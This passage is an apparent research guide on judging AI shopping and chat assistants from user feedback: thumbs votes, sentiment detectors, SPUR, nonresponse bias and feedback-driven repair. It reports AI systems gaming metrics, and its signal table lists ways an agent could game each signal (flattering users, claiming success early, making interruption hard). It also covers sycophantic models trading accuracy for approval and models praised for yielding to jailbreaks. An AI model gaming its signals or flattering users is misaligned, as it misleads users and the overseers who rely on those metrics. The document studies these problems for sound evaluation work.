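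These exact figures are unreliable, because the tables in Liu and colleagues' paper imply that feedback makes up about 83 per cent of messages in one count, 67 per cent in another and 25 per cent in a third. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and a newer one may well do better, but developers can't know that without checking. They should repeat the check for each new version of the agent, because users may write differently to it, which would change the error rates. The check has to include messages that the detector didn't flag, since any feedback it missed will be among them.

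The sentiment detector that Nam and colleagues used, for example, at first labelled many pasted error messages as angry, so they added a step that separates what the developer wrote from what the computer printed. Its labels then matched those of two human readers for 75 per cent of a sample, with 85 per cent agreement on negative messages and 75 per cent on neutral ones. If the neutral sample came from messages that the detector had labelled neutral, as the description suggests, it missed sentiment in about 19 per cent of all messages, more than twice as many as it found. Nam and colleagues recommend using the detector to find conversations worth reading, and missing many messages does little harm for that purpose.

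### Estimating satisfaction from a whole conversation

One message can easily mislead, so some developers instead estimate how satisfied the user was with the conversation as a whole. Lin and colleagues built a method for this called SPUR and tested it on Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose chatbot. It uses GPT-4 in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users rated with a thumb and lists up to three ways in which each user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
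2. It condenses these lists, batch by batch, into a rubric with ten signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and ten signs of dissatisfaction, such as negative feedback.
3. In each new conversation, it looks for every sign and rates from 1 to 10 how much the ones it finds probably affected the user's satisfaction. The final score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction, so it can run from −100 to 100.

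After learning from about 400 rated conversations, SPUR predicted users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of other conversations with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 75.4 out of 100. GPT-4 without the rubric scored 68.3, and a simple regression on a numerical representation of the text scored 73.3, so the gain is modest. The rubric's greater benefit is showing developers which signs produced a low score. A ready-made reward model scored only 52.7, probably because it learned the preferences of people who had not taken part in the conversations.

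The rubric doesn't transfer well between products. On three collections of task-oriented dialogues, rubrics learned from each collection beat the Copilot rubric by an average of 13 per cent. Copilot's users were often dissatisfied because of inaccurate information. Users of a booking chatbot were more often dissatisfied because they had to do the searching themselves or settle for an option they liked less. A shopping assistant would probably need its own rubric too.

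Running GPT-4 on every Copilot conversation would have cost too much, so Lin and colleagues trained cheap classifiers to copy its labels for gratitude and negative feedback, and ran them on live traffic for a week. Users gave more of their praise with the thumbs buttons and more of their complaints in writing. Developers who count only thumbs will therefore tend to overestimate how well the agent is doing.

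Lin and colleagues weighted scores like 75.4 by how common each verdict was, so a method can score well and still miss many users in the minority. Those are usually the dissatisfied users. *CAUSE*, a study of task-oriented dialogue, describes the usual benchmarks as heavily skewed towards satisfied users. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) re-ran SPUR on the same three collections and reported scores between 32 and 67 per cent, compared with the 59 to 74 that Lin and colleagues had reported. At least some of the drop is because the re-run included a neutral verdict, which SPUR was never designed to give.

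The hardest test of such methods so far, *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), compares them with users' ratings of individual answers. It uses 6,474 answers that 90 people rated from 1 to 5 while planning recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study.

| Method | Correlation with the user's rating | F1 for dissatisfied answers |
|---|---|---|
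| SPUR-style rubric | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| General quality rubric (Prometheus) | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| The same user's rating of the nearest past answer | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| LLM judge with a memory of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The judge in the last row first reads the user's ratings from other kinds of task. It writes down what raises an answer for that person from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5, then applies those thresholds to the new answer. Finally, it adjusts the scores to the spread of the user's past ratings. Reusing an old rating does almost as well without judging the new answer, so most of the improvement in correlation seems to come from knowing how generously someone rates. The memory is more useful for finding dissatisfaction than for improving correlation.

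The test probably understates SPUR's performance, because all the language-model methods in the comparison ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and Lin and colleagues had warned that small models struggle to score rubric items. But even with the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, the judge with a memory reached a correlation of only 0.42 on a subset of 20 users. The participants were mostly students writing in Chinese, and the researchers paid them for each conversation. In a product where users rate one answer in 180, few people would give enough ratings to build a memory.

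Other recent work tries to make the estimate cheaper or more sensitive. *BoRP* (2026) computes the score from the numbers inside a language model as it processes the conversation, because models that write out a verdict tend to choose the middle of the scale. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) trains ordinary statistical models on features of coding sessions and compares them with an LLM judge. High agreement figures in this field need checking. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), human reviewers agreed with a model's satisfaction scores in over 87 per cent of cases, but they read the same transcripts as the model, and nobody asked the users how satisfied they were. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) already measures user experience with SPUR's score, so any error in the score carries over into its findings.

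### What users do with the result

Other signals come from clicks and visits, which are easier to count than sentiment but often harder to interpret. Regenerating an answer usually means the user disliked it, although someone looking for gift ideas may just want more of them. Copying text suggests that the user found it useful or wants to check it elsewhere. A customer who leaves the chat may have found the boots she wanted or given up. *BoRP* points out that a long session can reflect immersion or confusion.

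People who come back the next week may be satisfied, but they may also return out of habit or because their task isn't finished. Among Google's developers, average sentiment in one four-week period correlated only weakly (0.15) with use of the assistant in the next, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation. When someone doesn't return, the product team doesn't learn which answer drove them away or why.

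Nam and colleagues note that developers of code completion had a better measure, the share of suggestions that programmers accept, but that it doesn't suit chat, where there is often nothing to accept. Agents bring something like it back. They change a file, a calendar or an order, and the user then keeps the change or reverses it. Four outcome signals follow from this:

- **Edits kept.** The share of the agent's text or code that is still there after a set time, such as a week. Cursor already rewards its coding agent for edits that users keep. A line may also survive because nobody has read it, or disappear because the user dropped the whole feature.
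- **Actions undone.** The user cancels a booking or restores a deleted file. An undo within a minute probably means that the agent made a mistake, while one three weeks later may mean that plans changed.
- **Purchases returned.** Some products come back more often than others, and some customers order two sizes on purpose. The shop should therefore compare the boots that the assistant chose with the same boots bought without it.
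- **Tasks taken over.** The user stops the agent and finishes the job by hand. If the shop records only the chat, a customer who closes the assistant and finds other boots through the search box looks the same as one who left satisfied, so it has to link the two sessions.

All four can miss failures that the user never discovers or doesn't bother to fix. For example, if a customer keeps leaky boots because returning them is a nuisance, the sale counts as a success.

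### A chatbot tuned to each signal

An early experiment on BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot, shows what can happen when an agent is optimised for such a signal. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) labelled 3.1 million of the bot's replies good or bad by what the user did next. One version counted a reply as good if the user answered it at all, while others required the answer to be long, or to be cheerful. They trained a classifier on each set of labels, had the bot draft 20 replies to each message and sent the one the classifier scored highest. Crowdworkers then compared these replies with the original bot's, and a language model checked them for unwanted behaviour.

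| What counted as a good reply | Comparisons won minus lost | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User answered | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 5 words or more | +5.0 points | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 words or more, not negative | +8.5 points | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 words or more, positive | +6.5 points | 9.5% | 6.0% |
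| 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the 20-word and joy versions beat the original by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.05). Choosing replies that tended to keep the conversation going made the bot no better and noticeably more controversial, possibly because provoked users are likely to write back. More worryingly, crowdworkers liked the 20-word version best even though it was more often unfriendly, so a developer who looked only at the preference scores would have released it.

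The joyful version halved the share of controversial replies, and Meta has since chosen to train on a similar signal, the Love reaction. But Pang and colleagues point out that a bot that avoids controversy may steer people away from serious subjects, such as injustice or a bad day. Almost every version asked more questions than the original, and the joyful one sought information in 49 per cent of its replies, up from 32.5 per cent. These changes came from a single round of choosing among 20 drafts, which is much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning.

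### Choosing a signal

A signal's frequency determines how soon developers can see a change. If customers return one purchase in 50, the shop needs about 5,000 purchases to collect 100 returns. The signal's direction has to be clear, so that everyone agrees whether a rise is good. Session length fails this test. Delay matters because a signal that takes a month to arrive can't guide weekly releases. Developers should also ask whether the signal reflects lasting benefit, something the user would still be glad of later, and how an agent could raise it without helping anyone. The ratings below are judgements about a typical product, except where they draw on the findings of the studies above.

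| Signal | Frequency | Direction | Delay | Link to lasting benefit | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing or correcting | Fairly high | Mostly bad | One message | Moderate | Make mistakes harder to notice |
| Thanking | Low | Mostly good | One message | Weak | Flatter the user or claim success early |
| Regenerating | Varies | Mostly bad | Seconds | Weak | Offer many options every time |
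| Abandoning the chat | High | Unclear | Minutes | Weak | End every reply with a question |
| Returning next week | Known for every user | Mostly good | A week or more | Uncertain | Leave work unfinished |
| Edit kept | Known for every edit | Mostly good | Days | Strong if the user checked it | Make only small, safe edits |
| Action undone | Low | Mostly bad | Minutes to days | Fairly strong | Prefer actions that can't be undone |
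| Purchase returned | Low | Bad | Weeks | Strong | Recommend goods that can't go back |
| Task taken over | Moderate | Mostly bad | Minutes to hours | Fairly strong | Make it hard to interrupt |

No signal does well on every criterion, and the fast ones tend to be weakly linked to benefit. The shop could read a sample of corrected conversations every day to find faults, and count takeovers and cancelled orders every week to compare versions of the assistant. Returns come in too slowly for either job, but the shop can use them to check whether the faster signals are reliable. Every few months, it would compare the return rate of orders that customers had corrected along the way with that of uncorrected orders for the same products. If the corrected orders weren't returned more often, the correction may have fixed the problem, and the shop should stop counting those orders as failures.

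## Where user signals mislead as measurements

A customer's sincere thumbs-down can still mislead the developers who count it. The customers who vote may differ from those who stay silent, and most vote before they know how the purchase turned out. Some approve of an answer because they can't tell it is wrong, or because they wanted help that the shop shouldn't give. Even a perfect detector would not fix these errors, which add to the detection errors described earlier.

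### When some users respond more than others

Suppose 10,000 customers use version A of the shopping assistant and another 10,000 use version B. Satisfied customers normally press thumbs-up 1 per cent of the time, and dissatisfied customers press thumbs-down 5 per cent of the time. Version B satisfies fewer people, but its warmer tone makes those it satisfies press thumbs-up twice as often.

| | Version A | Version B |
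|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 8,000 (80%) | 7,500 (75%) |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 150 |
| Thumbs-down | 100 | 125 |
| Positive share of votes | 44% | 55% |

Version B leaves 500 more customers dissatisfied, yet its rating is 10 points higher. Let s be the true share of satisfied customers, u the rate at which satisfied customers vote and d the rate at which dissatisfied customers vote. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is then s/(1 − s) × u/d. This is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 for A and 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 for B. The developers can't tell from the votes alone whether s or u/d has changed. More traffic wouldn't help, because a million customers per version would give the same percentages.

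Real response rates are often this low, as Nam and colleagues found among Google's developers. People also stay silent for reasons that have little to do with the answer. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, about 78 people gave a reason for not submitting feedback. Of these, 27 didn't know about the option, 21 lacked the time or interest and 7 didn't know how. A more visible button could therefore bring in new voters and change the score even if the agent stayed the same.

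If the shop knows the response rates, it can correct the distortion by dividing each count by its rate. For A, 80/0.01 gives 8,000 satisfied customers and 100/0.05 gives 2,000 dissatisfied ones, so the shop gets the correct figure of 80 per cent. For B, the calculation works only with the new rate of 2 per cent. With the old rate, it gives 15,000 satisfied and 2,500 dissatisfied customers, or 86 per cent. The shop can spot this mistake because the total is 17,500 and only 10,000 people used B. But a total near 10,000 doesn't prove the rates right, because an error in one can offset an error in the other. The method works only if the rates hold for the version in question, and the shop can learn them only by finding out how satisfied the customers who gave no feedback were.

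The shop needs to ask a random sample of customers whether they are satisfied. If it asks 1,000 customers of each version and everyone answers, it can expect about 800 satisfied customers with A and 750 with B, regardless of who clicks the thumbs. In practice, some people won't answer. If 60 per cent of satisfied and 40 per cent of dissatisfied customers reply, the survey shows 86 per cent satisfaction for A and 82 per cent for B. Both figures are too high, but A still scores higher. If B's warm tone also raised the reply rate of its satisfied customers to 80 per cent, both versions would score 86 per cent. The survey therefore works only if people who skip the question resemble those who answer, or at least if skipping follows the same pattern in both versions.

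The shop can calculate how much depends on this assumption. With A, 560 of the 1,000 customers answered, and 480 of them were satisfied. If all 440 silent customers were dissatisfied, the true share of satisfied customers would be 48 per cent, and if all were satisfied, it would be 92 per cent. The range is as wide as the share of customers who didn't answer, so surveying more customers won't narrow it unless a larger share of them answer.

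High response rates are possible when people agree in advance to give ratings. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a small deployment in which researchers asked participants to rate every analysis they completed. They received 96 ratings for 111 conversations (86.5 per cent), and the true response rate may be higher because one analysis could take several conversations. A shop could recruit a similar panel, but it would be somewhat less representative, since people who agree to rate everything may be more patient than the average customer.

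Nonresponse can distort trends as well as comparisons. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used language models to flag conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the exchange could leave the user with false beliefs, or that the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. The flagged share rose over the year, which may reflect a change in users or a change in which users leave ratings. For example, if a better model makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the rated sample.

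### Approval of wrong answers

Customers know whether the assistant was polite, but few know whether it was right about a waterproof lining until it rains. Before that, they have to judge the answer by how convincing it sounded.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares accuracy with approval for four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one had no special instructions, and two were told to agree with the user, one mildly and one strongly. The researchers tested all four on ordinary knowledge questions, and then on questions where a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

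| Instructions | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy after pushback | Satisfaction compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The version that best withstood pressure was the least popular, and people found it less respectful than the other three. The ratings of the other versions didn't differ significantly, so a developer with only those ratings couldn't have distinguished an assistant that ended up with the right answer 60 per cent of the time from one that did so 9 per cent of the time.

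Nobody rated the answers that the researchers checked, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The policy topics had no correct answer, so participants had little chance to catch a mistake. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed with people, and Naveed and Fain can't say which change lowered the objective version's scores. In a second study, 198 people revised two emails using the assistant's feedback, and an automated grader found no significant difference in final quality between versions of the assistant. An agreeable assistant may therefore do little harm to the result on easy tasks.

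Unlike the participants in that experiment, Claude's users were rating conversations about their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that flagged conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation, even when the text contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief. These users had no reason to complain, since they didn't know they had been misled. The evidence is only correlational. Users rated the whole conversation and never saw a more accurate alternative, and the classifiers that flagged the conversations make mistakes. But the pattern was similar across topics, so a preference for particular topics probably doesn't explain it.

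The remedy is to ask customers only about what they can observe and to check the rest separately. Suppose reviewers compare 200 random baskets with what customers had asked for, and find 166 correct and 34 wrong. The customers had approved 136 of the correct baskets (82 per cent) and 24 of the wrong ones (71 per cent). Approval would then depend only slightly on correctness. Correcting another 10 per cent of all baskets would raise approval by about one percentage point, and a friendlier greeting could easily raise it more. Separate checks work only if reviewers understand what the customer wanted and can establish the facts. A program can check delivery dates and prices, but the customer has to judge whether a gift suited someone's father.

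### Ratings that come too early

Users can also misjudge good help when they have felt the effort but not yet the benefit. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research experiment, 297 people wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen participants had to use extra panels to specify the reader, aim and scope, and then choose how to divide up the task, before the assistant produced a draft. The other 144 had an ordinary chat window beside the document, which everyone used for the second brief.

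The panels improved the first brief by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, a standardised difference of 0.29, which is usually considered small. The same people also wrote slightly better second briefs without the panels (a standardised difference of 0.21). Yet right after the first brief, they rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale than the other group did, and felt less in control. They also reported a heavier mental workload, 4.71 against 3.96 out of 10.

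A developer who relied on the helpfulness rating would have removed the panels. That might have been reasonable, because people who used them spent 28 minutes on the first brief instead of 16, and some wouldn't want to spend 12 more minutes for a small gain in quality. The rating combines the quality of the help with the time it takes, and the developer needs to see them separately. The quality scores are also imperfect, because the language model that graded the briefs agreed only moderately with human raters. The humans saw a larger benefit on a subset of 107 briefs, but they could also see the formatting, and the additional headings in panel users' briefs may have raised their ratings. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

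The experiment also does not show that a later rating would have been fairer, because Kewenig and colleagues asked about helpfulness only once. They did invite people back after three days to test their memory of what they had written about. Among those who returned, 65 per cent of the panel group could name the topic of the first brief, compared with 46 per cent of the others.

But only about half returned, so asking later brought back the problem of nonresponse. The researchers first checked that the two groups had returned at similar rates (49.1 and 49.7 per cent). They also found that 26 characteristics together could not predict who dropped out, although people who had written a better first brief were somewhat more likely to return. Finally, they used multiple imputation, which predicts each missing answer from the person's other data and repeats this many times, here 50, to reflect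 the uncertainty. Among people who returned, the panels had multiplied the odds of remembering the first topic by an estimated 5.1. With imputation, the estimate fell to 3.2 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.5). Imputation assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would have answered alike whether or not they returned, and the recorded data can't confirm that.

User ratings of Claude offer weak evidence that approval drops once people see the consequences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found some conversations in which users had acted on the AI's judgement or sent a message it had drafted, and often regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Users rated these conversations well below average, but rated conversations that carried only the risk of this above average. The comparison is partly circular, because the classifier used expressions of regret to help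 find the conversations. Most users who regret a message also never go back to change their rating.

The shop from the earlier example asks a random sample of customers about the basket immediately and about the product two weeks after delivery. To separate a change of mind from a change in who answers, it should compare the two answers only for customers who gave both. If 300 did, and 40 of them switched from approval to disapproval while 10 switched the other way, the early figure was 10 points too favourable for this group. The developers should calculate this change separately for each version of the assistant, since one that oversells its choices will lose more approval than one that admits their faults. The method assumes that customers who answer twice are typical, and that they are rating the assistant's choice of product, not the delivery.

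### Feedback from users with other aims

A customer might ask the assistant to help her claim that boots she wore out had arrived damaged. It writes a persuasive complaint, and she presses thumbs-up. The answer did what she wanted, so her rating is accurate, but the shop would be wrong to count it as a success.

Liu and colleagues found signs that user praise can be misleading when they studied the public chat collections LMSYS and WildChat. From each, they took 1,000 requests whose answers users had praised, 1,000 whose answers users had criticised and 1,000 at random. They scored the wording of the requests with Perspective API, which estimates how toxic a text is. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read examples, they saw that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. Many of the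 praised requests in LMSYS were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and the users praised it to encourage it to go further. Such praise is a way of getting more help, so it is a poor measure of the last answer's quality.

The differences were small, and the study used an unreliable detector to identify praise and criticism. Toxic wording is also a poor measure of harm, since a polite request for something dangerous would score low. However, refusals in the same study made up less than 3 per cent of answers in every group and were about as common before praise as before criticism, so few of the complaints came from people the model had rightly refused.

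Developers can deal with this by deciding whether the assistant should have helped before they count the vote. A reviewer or an LLM judge applies the shop's policy to the request and the answer without seeing the user's reaction. An answer that broke the policy then counts as a failure even if the customer praised it, and so does a needless refusal that the customer accepted without complaint. This works only as well as the policy, which has to cover cases like the worn-out boots.

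Some people give false feedback on purpose, whether as a joke, to promote or damage a product, or to get a refund. When few users vote, a small group can have a large effect. In the earlier example, 40 extra thumbs-up would raise version A from 44 to 55 per cent, though 40 people are only 0.4 per cent of its users. The shop's limit of one vote per result helps, as long as nobody controls many accounts. A random sample gives better protection because people can't volunteer for it. Discarding the votes of anyone who often disagrees with the majority is riskier, because those customers may be honest people with unusual needs.

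### What an average hides

Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 customers need wide-fitting shoes. A new version of the assistant raises satisfaction from 80 to 84 per cent among the other 9,000, but it handles width badly, so satisfaction among the 1,000 falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Overall satisfaction rises from 80 to 81.6 per cent, and the developers count the release as a success, although it has let down 200 more of the customers who need wide shoes. The developers wouldn't notice the problem from thumbs votes either. At the usual response rates, those 1,000 customers would have given the old version about 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, and the new one 6 and 20, which is far too few votes for a routine comparison.

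The same reaction can also mean different things in different groups. Liu and colleagues scored the quality of users' requests, such as how specific they were. In WildChat, where people mostly brought their own tasks, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were pleased to get a good answer to a hard question. In LMSYS, which contains many jailbreak attempts, the requests that led to praise had the lowest average quality. A developer who averaged across both datasets would miss this difference.

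Star ratings posed a related problem well before chatbots were common. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) analysed 148,000 ratings that eBay shoppers had given to Spanish translations of product titles. Half of the titles averaged five stars. Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the translations, and their average ratings showed no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Shoppers gave one title for bean seeds 1 star, while the experts gave it 4.66.

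The shoppers weren't necessarily careless, since the experts barely agreed with one another either (a kappa of 0.12). Product titles are strings of keywords, so it is hard to say what a good translation of one would be. Kreutzer and colleagues also note that shoppers may have been rating the photo, the product or the whole purchase, and that some may have voted maliciously. Averaging more ratings cancels out random differences between shoppers, but it doesn't correct for ratings of something other than the translation. Training on the star ratings brought no significant improvement. The team had more success with a task-based signal, which measured how well the title a shopper clicked matched her search terms.

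An average can move because the mix of users has changed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested this explanation for the rise in flagged conversations. Risky subjects, such as relationships, did become more common in the rated conversations, but the flagged share also rose within those subjects, so the change in mix couldn't explain the whole increase.

The shop can apply the same method by calculating satisfaction for each kind of request and combining the results with fixed weights. Grouping by request is often enough and requires less personal data, because a customer who needs a wide fitting will usually say so. The shop has to survey small groups at a higher rate than other customers, then give each of their answers less weight in the overall figure. It should also name the groups before it looks at the results, because if it compares 20 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level,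 about one will appear to have changed by chance alone. However, fixing the groups in advance protects only the minorities that somebody thought to include.

### Checks to run before trusting a signal

The shop can run most of these checks on data it already has. The tone test and the planted faults need a little preparation.

1. Compare the number of votes with the number that the supposed change in satisfaction would produce. If response rates had stayed the same, version B would have received 75 thumbs-up and 125 thumbs-down, a total of 200. It received 275, so something other than satisfaction changed.
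2. Change only the tone. Give a random group of customers the same assistant with friendlier opening lines. If the score rises while corrections, takeovers and returns stay the same, part of the score measures friendliness.
3. Plant faults for paid testers who know that some baskets may be wrong, never for customers. If they approve of boots that are only water-repellent nearly as often as of waterproof ones, the shop shouldn't use approval to measure whether the assistant gets product details right.
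4. Recalculate the score without the most active 1 per cent of voters. A large shift means that a few people determine the result, whether or not they are honest.
5. Read 50 praised conversations in full, chosen at random, and count the answers that the assistant should never have given.
6. Look up the most important small groups by request type, and count how many people in each responded. A group with 15 responses needs a survey of its own before anyone concludes that it is doing well.
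7. Go back to earlier pairs of versions whose return rates the shop now knows, and see how often the signal favoured the version with fewer returns. With ten pairs, a coin toss would get at least eight right about 5 per cent of the time, so eight is a reasonable pass mark. Developers shouldn't use a signal that does worse to choose between versions.

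## Turning feedback into test cases and repairs

The shop can learn from a trustworthy signal that an order went wrong, but seldom what to change. The customer who typed "no, *waterproof*" was reporting the wrong boots, but the cause could have been a misread request, a bad search or a faulty catalogue entry, and each needs a different repair.

### From a complaint to a tested repair

The usual procedure has six steps:

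1. Sample conversations, some with complaints and some at random, to include failures that nobody reported.
2. Read each log, including the agent's internal steps, and write down the first thing that went wrong. Later errors often follow from it.
3. Group the notes by cause and count them.
4. Write a test case for each important group, with a starting state, a request and a pass condition clear enough that two reviewers would reach the same verdict.
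5. Run the unchanged agent on the new test several times.
6. Change the instructions, the tools or the model, then rerun the new test and all the old ones.

Google and Microsoft both sell tools that automate much of this. The service described in Google Cloud's *Evaluate your agents* sorts failed cases into "loss clusters". The tool that Melnyk and Dai describe does this only when there are at least ten failures, and otherwise reads them one by one. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (November 2026) warns that a cluster with an AI-written explanation doesn't prove the diagnosis and still needs investigating. Some clusters come from unclear instructions, but others come from missing data or a broken tool, which rewording the instructions can't fix.

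If developers don't also run the test on the unchanged agent, they may credit a repair that did nothing. An old failure may not recur even without a repair, because the agent's output varies, the catalogue has changed or the test leaves out whatever caused the problem. Microsoft's tool therefore counts a failure as repaired only if the unchanged agent still repeats it.

A recurring failure also needs its own pass-or-fail test, because an overall quality score can hide it. In one of Melnyk and Dai's simulated trips, the user switched to dorm rooms at a particular hostel, but the agent offered the earlier hotels again. The general grader flagged the error, but the conversation passed four other criteria and still scored 0.80 out of 1. A separate test found that the agent ignored users' changes in 21 per cent of conversations before the repair and 5 per cent afterwards. But the 21 per cent was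 only four conversations, so chance alone could explain the drop.

### The boots complaint, worked through

Suppose the shop's reviewers read 200 conversations, 120 with a complaint and 80 chosen at random, and find a fault in 95. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| First thing that went wrong | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The basket ignored a stated requirement | 41 |
| The delivery date was wrong | 22 |
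| The reply contradicted the basket | 14 |
| Other | 18 |

Twenty-four of the 41 ignored requirements concern waterproofing. According to the logs, the assistant understood the request and searched for "waterproof boots". The search tool matched any product with "water" in its description, and the assistant took the first pair under 120 euros without checking it. The tool and the instructions are therefore both partly at fault.

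The developers already have the boots test, with its frozen catalogue and basket check. They add two more tests, because an assistant could pass that test by always choosing the most heavily sealed boots, or by refusing whenever it was unsure. In one, no boots in the catalogue qualify, and the assistant passes if it leaves the basket empty and says so. In the other, the customer wants light, water-repellent shoes and should get them. The developers run each new test ten times per version, along with the 60 tests they already had.

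| Version | Waterproof boots | No boots qualify | Water-repellent shoes | Older tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 58 of 60 |
| Instruction to check every requirement | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 58 of 60 |
| Search filter for "waterproof" | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 55 of 60 |
| Gentler filter and the instruction | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 58 of 60 |

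The instruction alone helps, but the assistant still has to pick good boots out of bad search results. The filter fixes the boot search but breaks three older tests, because the "waterproof" field is blank for tents and phone cases and the filter removes them. The looser filter keeps products with a blank field, and the instruction makes the assistant read their descriptions. Without the older tests, the developers would have released the first filter and learned about the missing tents from customers.

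A version that fails one time in ten will still pass ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so serious failures need more than ten runs. The developers would consider a different model only if the assistant still chose badly with correct search results and clear instructions. A new model changes how the assistant handles every request, so it needs the most retesting.

The tests should use a copy of the order system. Microsoft points out that an evaluation actually runs the agent's tools, so it can change connected systems even if nobody adopts the new version. Here, running the tests on the live system could place real orders for 40 pairs of boots.

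### Why the proposer shouldn't grade

Google's and Microsoft's tools both use a language model to suggest repairs, and both keep that step separate from grading. Google's rule is that whatever proposes a fix never grades it, and Microsoft's *Agent optimizer overview* describes one model that writes candidate versions and another that scores them. According to Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry*, a change goes forward only if quality holds across the full set of tests. These accounts come from the tools' developers, so they are better evidence of how the tools work than of how well they perform.

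The reasoning behind the rule is sound. If the proposing model wrongly treats "water-repellent" as meaning waterproof, it will write that error into the instructions and then pass the result. A model that grades its own proposals can also drift towards the kinds of replies it tends to score highly, such as longer and more confident ones, whether or not they help the customer get better boots.

Even with a separate grader, an optimiser can choose a candidate that scored well by luck. The one that Microsoft (2026) described in June scores the current agent and all the candidates on the same tasks, then ranks them. If it tries 20 candidates on 50 tasks, and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing any task, the best score will typically be about 90 per cent, even though no candidate is better than the others. The tool that Microsoft described in November reduces this problem by splitting the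 failed conversations into two groups, one for suggesting changes and one for testing them. When there are too few conversations to split, it uses a single set and reports the limitation. It also scores each candidate on whether the selected failure has gone and, separately, on whether the agent's general behaviour has got worse.

### The dispute over whether corrections help

Besides helping developers find a fault, the customer's correction could help a model write a better answer, which developers could then use as training data. Researchers disagree about whether this works.

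Liu and colleagues took requests whose answers had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each, one from the request alone and one from the request, the old answer and the complaint. In the LMSYS cases, a reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher 48 per cent of the time when given both the request and the complaint, and 19 per cent of the time when given only the request.

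They then trained two older models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 conversations with one kind of new answer or the other. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers to the 80 short questions in MT-Bench, which were written for testing, and to 500 longer, more complex requests from real users in WildBench.

| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench: request only | MT-Bench: with complaint | WildBench: request only | WildBench: with complaint |
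|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions and hurt in all four on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at what the user left unsaid, which hurts when the request is already precise. Complaints were also of limited use for choosing which requests to train on. Vicuna scored higher on MT-Bench when trained on requests that had drawn complaints than when trained on randomly chosen ones, but Mistral scored lower, and both had lower average scores on WildBench.

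Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the corrections work but the graders fail to detect this. To show this using cases with a known fault, they took 500 hard requests, mostly in coding and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. They had another model insert one error into each answer by swapping cause and effect, deleting an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. The same model also wrote short, casual complaints like those a user might send.

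Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each new answer dealt with the complaint. In a separate comparison, it chose the better of the two new answers without access to the complaint. The last column below covers only cases where the answer written with the complaint had fixed the fault and the other hadn't.

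| Data and model | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
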